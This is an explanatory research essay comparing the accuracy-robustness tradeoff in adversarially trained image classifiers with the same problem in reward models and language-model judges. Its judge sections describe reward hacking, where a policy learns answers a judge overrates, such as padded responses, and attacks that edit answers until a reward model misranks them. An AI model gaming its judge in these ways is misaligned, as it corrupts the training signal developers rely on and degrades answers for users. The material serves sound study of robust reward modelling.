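# Do scale and data shrink the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness in reward judges?

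## The tradeoff in image classifiers and its counterpart in reward judges

Language models are trained partly on scores from other models. The model in training, the policy, writes answers to a prompt. A second model, the judge, grades them, and training makes the highly graded answers more likely. A judge may be a reward model, which outputs a single number, or a language model that follows a grading prompt. Both kinds approximate a better standard, usually human preference or a known correct answer, and both make errors. A policy that trains against a judge for long enough tends to drift towards the answers that the judge overrates, which researchers call reward hacking.

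Image classification has an older and much better measured version of the problem. Small deliberate changes to a photograph can make an accurate classifier fail, and training a classifier to resist such changes usually reduces its accuracy somewhat on ordinary photographs. That loss is the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness, and larger networks and more data have reduced it in vision. Experiments can only partly settle whether they do the same for reward judges, because the answer also depends on which of several quantities "the tradeoff" refers to.

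### Adversarial examples and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model fail. The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cat and truck, with 10,000 test images. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of classifiers built to resist such attacks, gives the standard definitions. For an image x with correct label y and a set S of permitted changes, a change δ from S is a successful attack if the classifier assigns x + δ to a class other than y. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the classifier gets right. Robust accuracy is the share that it gets right for every δ in S. Since S includes making no change, robust accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy.

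Robustness results depend heavily on the choice of S. In the standard CIFAR-10 test, the attacker may change every colour value in an image, but each by at most 8/255 of its range, or about 3%. Croce and colleagues took this limit from earlier work, which had set it low enough that the correct label should stay the same. A picture of a horse should still be labelled "horse" after the attack, so a classifier that answers "deer" has made an error.

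Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a large network, because the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Benchmarks instead attack the images and count how many the network still classifies correctly. RobustBench uses AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, which a stronger attack could lower.

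The main defence is adversarial training: alter the training images so as to fool the current network, keep their correct labels, and train on those. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a min–max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\right]$$

The loss L is high when the network with parameters θ misclassifies the altered image x + δ. In the inner maximum, the attacker looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss most. The expectation averages this worst-case loss over images and labels from the data distribution D. In the outer minimum, the defender looks for parameters that make this average as low as possible.

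In practice both halves are solved approximately. For the inner one, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which starts from a random permitted change to the image. It then repeatedly computes how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and brings any pixel that has passed the limit back within it. The network then takes an ordinary training step on the altered images. Their wide CIFAR-10 network could reach 95.2% accuracy with ordinary training. After adversarial training it scored 87.3% on clean images and 45.8% under a 20-step attack.

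### Judges, policies and two kinds of reward

A reward model learns from comparisons. Each training item holds a prompt x, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_\ell$, and the usual loss, as Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, state it, is

$$-\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_\ell)\big)$$

where R is the judge's score and σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference in scores into a probability between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the preferred answer scores well above the rejected one. Only differences count, so a reward of 3 has no meaning of its own.

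Prompted language models can do the same job without comparisons. In the experiments of *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), a language-model judge was the only source of reward. Each run had 300 training steps, with 32 problems per step and eight answers per problem, so the policy had 76,800 chances to produce an answer that the judge would wrongly accept.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) supplied the terms used here to describe optimization against a judge. Proxy reward is the score from the judge being optimized against, and gold reward is the score from the standard that the judge learned to imitate. In practice that standard is what people would prefer, which is expensive to ask for repeatedly, so the experiments used a larger reward model in place of people. As optimization proceeds, proxy reward keeps rising, while gold reward rises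 to a maximum, called the peak gold reward, and then falls. The stretch after the peak is called overoptimization.

Optimization comes in two common forms. In best-of-n, the policy draws n answers to a prompt and keeps the one the judge scores highest, with no change to the policy's parameters. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the parameters step by step to raise the expected score, often minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting policy. The measure of "too far" is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

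$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

Here π is the optimized policy and π₀ is the starting policy. With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. At a divergence of one nat, answers sampled from π are, on geometric average, e ≈ 2.7 times as likely under π as under π₀.

For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. To derive this, let u be an answer's position, from 0 to 1, when all possible answers are ranked from lowest to highest by the judge's score. For a random draw, u is uniform. For the best of n draws, u has density $nu^{n-1}$, which is also the factor by which selection makes that answer more likely. The divergence is the average of log($nu^{n-1}$) over selected answers, which equals log n + (n−1)·E[log u], and E[log u] for the highest of n draws is −1/n.

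| n | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 |

The largest of these values of n is the largest that Gao and colleagues tried. Divergence grows with the logarithm of n, so each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples.

The formula is an upper bound, though much of the literature treats it as exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved the bound in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024), and *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) also gives it as a bound. The derivation assumes that the n draws never repeat. Beirami and colleagues give the counterexample of a policy with two equally likely outputs. Its true divergence can't exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, but the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when n² times the probability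 of the most likely answer is far below 1. It's probably safe to assume this for answers several sentences long, but not for a single number or a "yes".

They also showed that the selected answer beats a newly sampled answer, on the judge's own score, with probability at most n/(n+1), which is already 91% at n = 10. Most of the remaining 8.6 nats, from n = 10 to n = 60,000, come from moving further into the extreme tail of the judge's scores, where the judge's training data are likely to be thinnest.

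Reinforcement learning has no such formula, so researchers estimate the divergence from samples. Gao and colleagues found that, without a penalty, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more divergence than best-of-n for the same gain in reward, so the same number of nats is not equivalent across the two methods.

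### Three readings of "scale shrinks the tradeoff"

The claim that larger models shrink the tradeoff can mean three things. It can mean that robust accuracy rises, that the clean–robust gap (a model's clean accuracy minus its robust accuracy) narrows, or that models lose less clean accuracy through robustness training, measured against the best model trained without it. Only this loss of clean accuracy is a tradeoff in the strict sense, because it compares the robust model with the one that could have been trained instead.

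*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a CIFAR-10 classifier with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy, a gap of about 20 points. Its clean accuracy is only about 6 points below that of the best model without robustness training, which Bunzel (2026) puts at 99.50% in *VanillaBench*. Readers can easily mistake the 20-point gap for the accuracy lost by making a model robust, because papers on robust classifiers normally report the clean and robust accuracy of their own model but not the clean accuracy of an ordinary one. Bunzel built the benchmark to supply that missing figure.

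The gap and the cost can move in opposite directions. An ordinary classifier has no cost at all and an enormous gap: Mądry and colleagues had a network for handwritten digits that was right on 99.2% of clean images and on 6.4% after a simple one-step attack. A classifier that answers "cat" to everything has no gap, since no attack can change its mind, and it is right one time in ten. Robust accuracy ties the two together:

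$$\text{robust accuracy}=\text{best ordinary accuracy}-\text{cost}-\text{gap}$$

On CIFAR-10 the first term on the right has almost no room left to grow. Any further rise in robust accuracy must come from a smaller cost or a smaller gap, though the rise alone doesn't show which. Judges' accuracy on ordinary comparisons, by contrast, is well short of perfect and still improves with size, so a larger judge can become more robust in absolute terms without any change in its cost or gap. Much of the evidence on judges supports the first reading but has little bearing on the third.

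The measured drop in accuracy also depends on which ordinary model the robust one is compared with. Across 98 robust CIFAR-10 classifiers, Bunzel found a mean drop of 12.0 points against the best ordinary model, but 7.6 points against an ordinary model of the same or a closely related architecture. The matched comparison seems fairer for a question about scale. For judges, it would mean comparing the same base model, trained on the same preference data, with and without robustness training.

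### What corresponds to what

| Image classifier | Judge | How to measure it in a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | Agreement with the gold standard on ordinary pairs | Share of held-out answer pairs that the judge ranks as the gold standard does |
| Robust accuracy | Resistance to deceptive answers | Share of attacks after which the worse answer still scores below the better one |
| Accuracy as the attacker's limit grows | Peak gold reward, with the KL divergence at which it occurs | Gold reward at each stage while a policy optimizes the judge |
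| Cost of robustness | Agreement on ordinary pairs lost through robustness training | Difference from the best judge without that training |

The second row needs a definition of a successful attack. Bukharin and colleagues count an attack on a reward model as successful if it produces two answers that the model and the gold reward rank in opposite orders. An image attacker can assume that the correct label stays the same, because the limit on changes to the image is meant to preserve it. With text, someone has to check that the altered answer is actually worse.

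As with images, a robustness measurement is reliable only if the attack is strong. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, edit a rejected answer until it outscores the chosen one, trying 256 candidate edits per step for up to 512 steps. They report that smaller search budgets make judges look misleadingly strong. Bukharin and colleagues ran two attacks on the same small judges. A program that swaps in synonyms succeeded on 19% of test prompts with fifty tries per prompt, while a policy trained to attack the judges succeeded on all of them with four. They propose this trained attacker as a new way to evaluate a reward model's robustness. They say the only reliable measure known before it was how long a policy can train on the reward model before reward hacking begins, which is close to what the third row records.

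*Which Loopholes Get Found?* separates the first two rows during training. Every ten steps, the policy answers 100 test problems twice, and the experimenters count the answers of a given type that are wrong by the gold standard but that the judge accepts. They then subtract the same count taken before training, which removes the mistakes the judge would have made on ordinary answers and leaves the ones the policy caused.

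The analogy between image classifiers and reward judges is weakest on the attacker's budget. The benchmark fixes the image attacker's budget at 8/255, the size already used in the 2017 experiments, so higher robust accuracy reflects better defences. A policy's budget is not fixed. It grows with every extra sample and training step, and developers increase it on purpose because more optimization gives better answers up to the peak. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, treats the divergence K as a budget. In its construction, K nats are enough to single out one answer from about $e^K$ equally likely ones, or roughly 400 at 6 nats and 22,000 at 10. Even a count in nats may understate the pressure from a more capable policy, since, as Gao and colleagues point out, a very small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. They add that their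 policies were too weak to manipulate a judge actively, and that their scaling laws may break down once policies can. With a fixed budget, a classifier's robust accuracy can be a single number. The equivalent for a judge is a curve over divergence, and a judge that is better than its predecessor at every point on the curve can still give worse results if the policy trained on it reaches a higher divergence.

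## Which causes of the tradeoff more data or larger models can remove

Researchers have proposed three main causes for the cost of robustness, and scale would act differently on each.

| Cause | Effect of more data | Effect of a larger model |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can reverse cues that clean accuracy depends on | None | None, unless the model finds more reliable cues |
| The training set has too few examples to settle the robust rule | The cost shrinks towards zero | None by itself |
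| The model has too few parameters to fit the data smoothly | The required size goes up | The obstacle disappears |

The proofs behind these entries all concern simplified problems. They show that each cause can produce the tradeoff, but identifying which one does so in a given image set or judge requires measurement.

### A conflict built into the task

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) constructs a two-class problem that no classifier can solve both very accurately and robustly. The label y is +1 or −1. One strong feature, also +1 or −1, agrees with the label 95% of the time. Each of d weak features equals ηy plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, where η is small.

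With d = 10,000 and η = 3/√d = 0.03, a single weak feature has the right sign only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has the same mean of 0.03y and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. Ordinary training will rely on that average because it is more accurate than the strong feature.

An attacker who can change every feature by up to 2η, or 0.06, can shift each weak feature that far against the label. This moves their average from 0.03y to −0.03y, so it indicates the wrong class 99.9% of the time. The same shift is far too small to flip the strong feature, so a classifier that uses only that feature is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

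Anything better than 95% on clean inputs is expensive. Tsipras and colleagues proved that a classifier with a clean error of δ has a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta = 19\,\delta \qquad (p = 0.95)$$

where p is the reliability of the strong feature. At 96% clean accuracy the limit is 76%, and at 99% it is 19%. The factor of 19 has a simple origin. After the attack, a typical input has a correct strong feature and misleading weak ones. Statistically it is identical to an unaltered input from the opposite class whose strong feature happens to be wrong. The classifier can't tell the two apart, and any answer is right for only one of them. The unaltered inputs of this kind make up 5% of their class and the attacked ones 95%, so every point of clean accuracy gained on the former costs 19 points of robust accuracy on the latter.

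The argument uses the true probabilities rather than a training set, so neither more data nor a larger network can help. The loss in accuracy remains about 5 points, which is how often the strong feature is wrong.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) replied in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that photographs differ from the toy problem, where noise makes the classes overlap and the attacker can move each weak feature by the full distance between the class averages. They found the nearest image of a different class for every training image in CIFAR-10. Even the closest pair differed by 0.212 of the colour range in at least one colour value, while the attacker could change each value by at most 0.031. In three other image sets, the separation was also at least three times the attacker's limit, leaving aside a few duplicated or very noisy images.

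If images of different classes always differ by at least 2r, a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and robust by assigning each image to the class that has the nearest member. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it within r of its own class and more than r from every other class, so the classifier still labels it correctly. Yang and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff comes from current training methods and isn't intrinsic to image classification.

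That objection to the toy problem seems right, but its proof is limited because the classifier must know every possible image of each class. *On Continuity of Robust and Accurate Classifiers* (2023) also says that overlapping classes don't explain the tradeoff, but it does not assume that any neural network can represent the true boundary.

One network that Yang and colleagues adversarially trained on CIFAR-10 correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images, but only 44% of attacked test images. It evidently had enough parameters to resist attacks on images it had seen, which suggests that the practical difficulty is a shortage of training examples.

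### Too few examples

Robust accuracy can require many more examples than clean accuracy, even when the two don't conflict. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved this for two Gaussian classes. An example of class y is a list of d numbers equal to yθ plus noise, where θ is an unknown vector with entries of size about 1. The noise's standard deviation σ is a small constant times $d^{1/4}$, so in high dimensions each number is mostly noise.

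One labelled example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. The learner classifies a new input by the sign of its inner product with that example. Over d numbers, the signal adds up to about d, while the noise partly cancels to a small fraction of d.

An attacker who shifts every number by ε against the template can do much more damage, because the shifts don't cancel. They lower the inner product by ε times the sum of the template's absolute entries, or roughly εσd when noise dominates the template. Averaging n examples divides the template's noise by √n, which reduces the damage to about εσd/√n. For small ε, the signal is larger than the damage once n exceeds roughly ε²σ², which is a constant times ε²√d. With a fixed ε, a hundredfold increase in dimension therefore requires ten times as many examples.

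Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm, linear or otherwise, can improve on this by more than a factor of about log d. With fewer examples, the learner is so uncertain about θ that a small shift makes its best estimates of the two classes' distributions coincide.

With some kinds of data, robustness can require no extra examples. If every number is +1 or −1, like a pixel in a black-and-white picture, the classifier can round its inputs. Rounding erases any change smaller than 1, so a single example is enough again. When Schmidt and colleagues built a similar step into networks for handwritten digits, which are nearly black and white, the networks needed significantly fewer examples to become robust. On CIFAR-10, the step made no significant difference. The right architecture can therefore sometimes reduce the amount of data needed, if someone knows which changes the network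 should ignore.

A shortage of data can also reduce clean accuracy. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an example in which the true function is a staircase that equals 0 near 0, 1 near 1, 2 near 2 and so on. Almost all inputs are whole numbers, where the line y = x gives the same values. From 40 examples, ordinary training finds roughly that line, which predicts well at whole numbers missing from the training set. Robust training also requires the output to be flat around each whole number in the training set, so it produces an irregular staircase that fits those steps but misses the others.

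With 25,000 examples, the training set contains every whole number, and the robust curve has lower clean error than the ordinary one because it is also right on the rare inputs between whole numbers. When Raghunathan and colleagues made the true function flat, robust training helped at every sample size. The tradeoff arises because the robust rule is more complicated than the ordinary one and takes more examples to learn.

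Adding a correctly labelled training example can increase a model's error. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) analyses a learner that picks the smallest coefficients consistent with its data. Suppose the true rule in three dimensions is y = x₁, with coefficients (1, 0, 0). Trained on the single input (0, 0, 1), whose label is 0, the learner picks (0, 0, 0). If the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct label of 1, the learner picks (½, ½, 0). The first coefficient is now closer to its true value, but the second, which was correct, is now wrong. If x₁ has a variance of 1 and x₂ a variance of 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to 2.75. A third example, such as (1, 0, 0) with label 1, determines all the coefficients and removes the error.

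The additional examples don't need human labels. In robust self-training, developers train an ordinary model, use it to label many unlabelled inputs, and then run robust training on all the data. Raghunathan and colleagues proved that, in noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the resulting model has no more clean error than the ordinary one, and attacks don't increase its error. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) had already proved that self-training closes the gap in Schmidt and colleagues' Gaussian problem, using no more labels than clean accuracy requires.

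On CIFAR-10 the 2020 experiments used one architecture throughout and added 500,000 unlabelled images:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with the unlabelled images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the unlabelled images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Robust training lowers accuracy by 7.9 points without the extra images and by 4.6 points with them, compared each time with an ordinary network trained on the same images. The half a million extra images therefore removed somewhat less than half of the loss. That is real progress, but the remaining 4.6 points are still far from the zero in the theorem.

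When the dataset is very small, adversarial training can lower even robust accuracy. *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* (2022) reports this effect for adversarial training against motion blur or changed lighting, in experiments with 20 or 50 photographs of birds. Adversarial training helped once the training set was larger.

### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that a small model which fits noisy data closely must be fragile. They measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant, the largest change in a function's output per unit of change in its input. For n examples in d dimensions and a model with p parameters, the constant is at least of the order of

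$$\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

up to logarithmic factors. In this formula σ² is the variance of the noise in the labels and ϵ is the amount by which the model's mean squared training error falls below σ². A model needs only about n parameters to fit n examples, but about nd to fit them with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with the size of the problem.

The theorem applies when the labels contain noise and the model fits part of it. The parameters must also be bounded in size, and the model's output must vary smoothly with them. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any smooth function of the inputs takes nearly the same value on almost all of them, as happens for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

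The proof depends on that last assumption. If labels of +1 and −1 are assigned by coin flips, a function with Lipschitz constant L has a chance of at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$ of fitting all n labels, because it is nearly constant over the inputs. A model with p parameters can represent effectively about $e^{p}$ different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For even one of them to fit, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the bound above.

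Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with earlier experiments by Mądry and colleagues on handwritten digits, in which robust accuracy rose from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. With 60,000 training images and an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, the estimate is 10 to 100 billion, while the robust networks of the time had at most about a billion. Bubeck and Sellke call the exercise highly speculative. Nobody knows the effective dimension well, and the estimate sets the constant in the bound to 1. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), which derives the law differently, gives explicit constants for both versions that include a factor of 1/512, so at realistic sizes the proven bound is much weaker than the estimate.

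The law also concerns training error and smoothness, and does not directly address robust accuracy on new inputs. It allows a large model to be smooth but does not guarantee it. Because n is in the numerator, more data at a fixed model size makes the bound worse for a model that keeps fitting the noise. Developers can avoid this by growing the model along with the data, or by stopping training before the model fits the noise, as Bubeck and Sellke point out. Preference labels meet the noise condition, since annotators often disagree. It is much less clear whether text satisfies anything like isoperimetry, although *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) does not require that assumption.

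### When more data or parameters fail to help

More data can widen the difference between robust and ordinary models. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) studies Gaussian classes in which each feature equals the label times μ, plus noise with standard deviation σ. Under the paper's loss function, a robust learner uses a feature only if the feature's average agreement with the training labels exceeds the attacker's limit ε.

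If ε is greater than μ, a learner with a small training set will sometimes keep the feature by chance. A larger training set brings the measured average closer to μ, so the learner discards the feature more reliably. The difference in clean loss therefore grows with every added example toward a positive limit. This is much the same conflict as in Tsipras and colleagues' problem, because the attacker can reverse what the feature indicates.

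If ε is less than μ, the difference eventually shrinks to zero, but it can grow for some time first. It grows for at least

$$2\left(\frac{\sigma}{\mu}\right)^2\log\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon/\mu}$$

examples when ε is more than about half of μ. For features as weak as those in the earlier example, with μ = 0.03 and σ = 1, and an attacker at 90% of μ, that is about 5,100 examples. A developer who watched only the first few thousand would extrapolate in the wrong direction.

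*The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) shows that the robust model's own clean loss can also get worse with more data. Against a weak attacker, the loss always improves as data is added. When ε is slightly below μ, it improves, worsens and then improves again, and the worsening stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches μ. Both papers rely mainly on a linear loss, which rewards large margins instead of counting mistakes, so their curves don't predict accuracy. However, Min and colleagues prove a similar result for the error rate against a strong attacker, in a highly simplified two-dimensional problem.

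The early experiments also disagreed on whether more data widens or narrows the tradeoff. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training improved clean accuracy when examples were few, especially on handwritten digits, and reduced it when they were plentiful. In 2019, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 shrank as the training set grew, and that adversarial training never reduced clean accuracy on the digits. They attributed the disagreement about digits to how the two groups had initialized their networks. Later results with larger networks and datasets are better evidence than either study.

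*Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2022) raises a more serious doubt about model size. It accepts Yang and colleagues' finding that image classes are well separated, but shows that a network may have to be extremely large to make use of that separation. About Nd parameters are enough to resist attacks on N training examples in d dimensions, but resisting attacks on new examples can take a number exponential in d, even when a linear boundary separates the classes and ordinary classification is easy. This would explain Yang and colleagues' 93% on training images and 44% on test images without assuming a shortage of data, because the network could be large enough to resist attacks on the images it was trained on but far too small to resist attacks on new ones.

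The result is a worst case, which limits its use as a prediction. Li and colleagues also prove that if separation is the only assumption, some problems require exponentially large networks even for clean accuracy, and they remark that practice looks quite different. Real data may also lie near a surface of much lower dimension k, in which case the required size is exponential in k instead of d. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates of k slightly above 10 for handwritten digits and about 40 for ImageNet. If the requirement were exactly $e^k$, a network would need about 22,000 parameters for digits and 2 × 10¹⁷ for ImageNet. The true constant in the exponent is unknown, so the second number is not an estimate of what ImageNet needs. The gap between the two numbers does show how networks could become robust on digits with modest growth but improve slowly on photographs for a very long time.

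### Answer length as a cue to quality

Better answers are often longer because they cover more of the question, so length helps a judge rank ordinary pairs. But length is also one of the easiest properties for a policy to change. Scale can stop a judge from relying on length, but only in some circumstances.

Suppose that annotators ignore length, that the better answer is longer in 70% of pairs, and that the content always shows which answer is better. A judge trained on few comparisons may still learn to prefer the longer answer. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) gives a theoretical reason why training that minimizes error favours simple features that are easy to fit over complex robust ones. But the shorter answer is better in 30% of pairs, which is 300 pairs out of 1,000 and 30,000 out of 100,000. A judge with enough capacity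 can fit all of those pairs only by reading the content, so more comparisons should correct the mistake.

The added comparisons may have to be of a particular kind. Ordinary pairs rarely include a wrong answer padded to five times its natural length, just as the staircase data rarely include inputs between the whole numbers. A policy under optimization will produce such answers if they score well, so the judge's training data need to include some of them with correct labels. Any given set of comparisons may also support only a limited amount of optimization.

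Now suppose that the judge can't always evaluate the content. It settles 60% of pairs that way, always correctly, and in the other 40% the longer answer is better 70% of the time. The judge can use length in the doubtful pairs or guess at random:

| | Uses length when in doubt | Ignores length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 88% | 80% |
| Pairs in which the policy has padded every worse answer | 60% | 80% |

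Ignoring length lowers clean accuracy by 8 points. More comparisons won't reduce that loss if the judge has already learned all it can from content, because length carries information about the pairs it can't settle on content. A larger judge might reduce it. If it could settle 90% of pairs on content, it would score 97% with length and 95% without, a loss of 2 points. In Tsipras and colleagues' problem, the reliability of the strong feature is a fixed property of the data. For a judge, it depends partly on how well the judge can read, check a calculation or follow an argument, so the conflict may be small for a better judge even if it looks permanent for a weaker one.

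Neither more data nor a larger model helps when the labels are biased toward length. Suppose annotators choose a padded answer over an unpadded one with the same content 60% of the time. Under the usual loss for reward models, a judge that fits these choices adds log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, to the padded answer's score. A thousand such comparisons estimate the 60% rate with a standard error of about 1.5 points, and a hundred thousand with one of about 0.15, so more data only makes the estimate of this bonus more precise. Adversarial training with the same annotators would reinforce the bonus, because they would tend to mark the padded answers as winners. The judge's accuracy on held-out labels would not reveal the problem, since those labels contain the same bias. Developers would have to change the labels, for instance by having annotators check answers against a verified solution, or by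 recording a padded copy as no better than the original.

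## What scale has done for image classifiers

Between 2017 and 2025, the best reported robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 44% to almost 75%, and clean accuracy rose too. RobustBench runs the same attacks on every classifier it lists, so results from different years are comparable. The table below lists leading entries up to April 2026, when a model from 2024 still ranked first. The last row is not on the leaderboard. Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) ran AutoAttack on their own model and reported the result in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*.

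| Year | Additional training images | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | None | 87.14 | 44.04 | 43.1 | 12.4 |
| 2019 | None, but a new loss function | 84.92 | 53.08 | 31.8 | 14.6 |
| 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 | 30.2 | 9.8 |
| 2020 | Photographs, with a larger network | 91.10 | 65.87 | 25.2 | 8.4 |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | 88.74 | 66.10 | 22.6 | 10.8 |
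| 2023 | 50 million synthetic, from a better generator | 93.25 | 70.69 | 22.6 | 6.3 |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68 | 73.71 | 20.0 | 5.8 |
| 2025 | Synthetic, with a vision transformer | 95.76 | 74.97 | 20.8 | 3.7 |

The accuracy loss in each row is the difference between that row's accuracy and 99.50%, Bunzel's figure for the best ordinary classifier. Because every row is compared with today's best classifier, the early losses look larger than they were at the time. Mądry and colleagues' network, in the first row, lost only 7.9 points against its own ordinary version.

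From 2017 to 2024 the gap and the cost each fell by slightly more than half. The gap started out much larger, so its decline accounts for 23 of the 30 points gained in robust accuracy. It shrank by 18 points up to 2020 and by only 5 in the next four years. The cost rose in 2021, in a model that used synthetic images instead of additional photographs, and fell again in 2023 with a better image generator.

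The 2019 row without extra images clearly shows the tradeoff. Its loss function, TRADES, is the ordinary loss plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on a clean image and on the attacked version. With the same architecture as in 2017, TRADES raised robust accuracy by 9 points and lowered clean accuracy by 2.

Small differences near the top of the ranking deserve some suspicion, since AutoAttack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues explain that the leaderboard supplements it with outside evaluations tailored to particular defences. MeanSparse, for example, adds to the 2024 model a component that suppresses small variations in its internal features. The modified model scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but an attack adapted to the new component lowered this to 73.10%, below the unmodified model's score. The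 leaderboard has no such outside evaluation for the transformer's 74.97%, but a large correction seems less likely because the transformer has no special component for an attacker to work around.

### More images and larger networks

The rows above differ in architecture, loss function and training length as well as scale. RobustBench allows a fairer comparison of sizes because it includes pairs of networks that the same team trained on the same kind of data. Each pair has one network with about 36 million parameters and one with about 267 million.

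| Additional images | Clean, small → large (%) | Robust, small → large (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs (2020) | 89.48 → 91.10 | 62.76 → 65.87 |
| 1 million synthetic (2021) | 87.33 → 88.54 | 60.73 → 64.20 |
| 100 million synthetic (2021) | 87.50 → 88.74 | 63.38 → 66.10 |

A sevenfold increase in size added 1.2 to 1.6 points of clean accuracy and about 3 points of robust accuracy. Without the additional photographs, the large network from the 2020 pair scored 85.29% clean and 57.14% robust. The photographs added nearly 6 points of clean accuracy and 9 of robust accuracy, far more than the extra parameters did. Size alone also has diminishing returns. In the work that used 1 million synthetic images, deepening the network from 70 layers to 106 raised robust accuracy by 0.4 points and did not raise clean accuracy.

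An early attempt to fit a scaling law to such results predicted very little gain from more compute. In *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) trained 320 CIFAR-10 networks with different sizes, loss functions, attack strengths and training lengths, some of them with 1 million synthetic images. They divided the range of training compute into 19 bins, took the best network in each, and found that robust accuracy grew in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.01. At that rate, ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by about 1.023, and a thousand times the compute would raise it from 60% to only about 64%.

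Later models did much better than that, probably because the fit describes a training recipe with too little data. Debenedetti and colleagues saw far better scaling in networks trained with synthetic images, and they found that model size mattered more once those images were available. They also copied a published setup with a reported robust accuracy of 63.58% but got 59.92%, despite checking their code and settings carefully. This unexplained difference of 3.7 points is larger than the usual gain from a sevenfold increase in parameters, so a trend across papers from different laboratories can show the effect of scale only roughly.

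Wu and colleagues isolated the effect of data more cleanly. They trained the same vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of small patches) several times on CIFAR-10, changing only the share of synthetic images in the training data. The robust accuracy figures below come from a 40-step attack, which is somewhat weaker than AutoAttack.

| Synthetic share | Clean (%) | Robust (%) | Gap |
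|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 77.16 | 56.85 | 20.3 |
| 10% | 88.89 | 62.63 | 26.3 |
| 50% | 93.28 | 71.29 | 22.0 |
| 90% | 94.40 | 73.77 | 20.6 |

With synthetic images, clean and robust accuracy both rose by about 17 points. The gap between them first widened by 6 points, then returned to its original size. The images therefore recovered most of the clean accuracy given up for robustness, an improvement that the gap alone doesn't show. Accuracy started unusually low because transformers overfit small datasets, so the 17-point gains shouldn't be taken as typical of other architectures.

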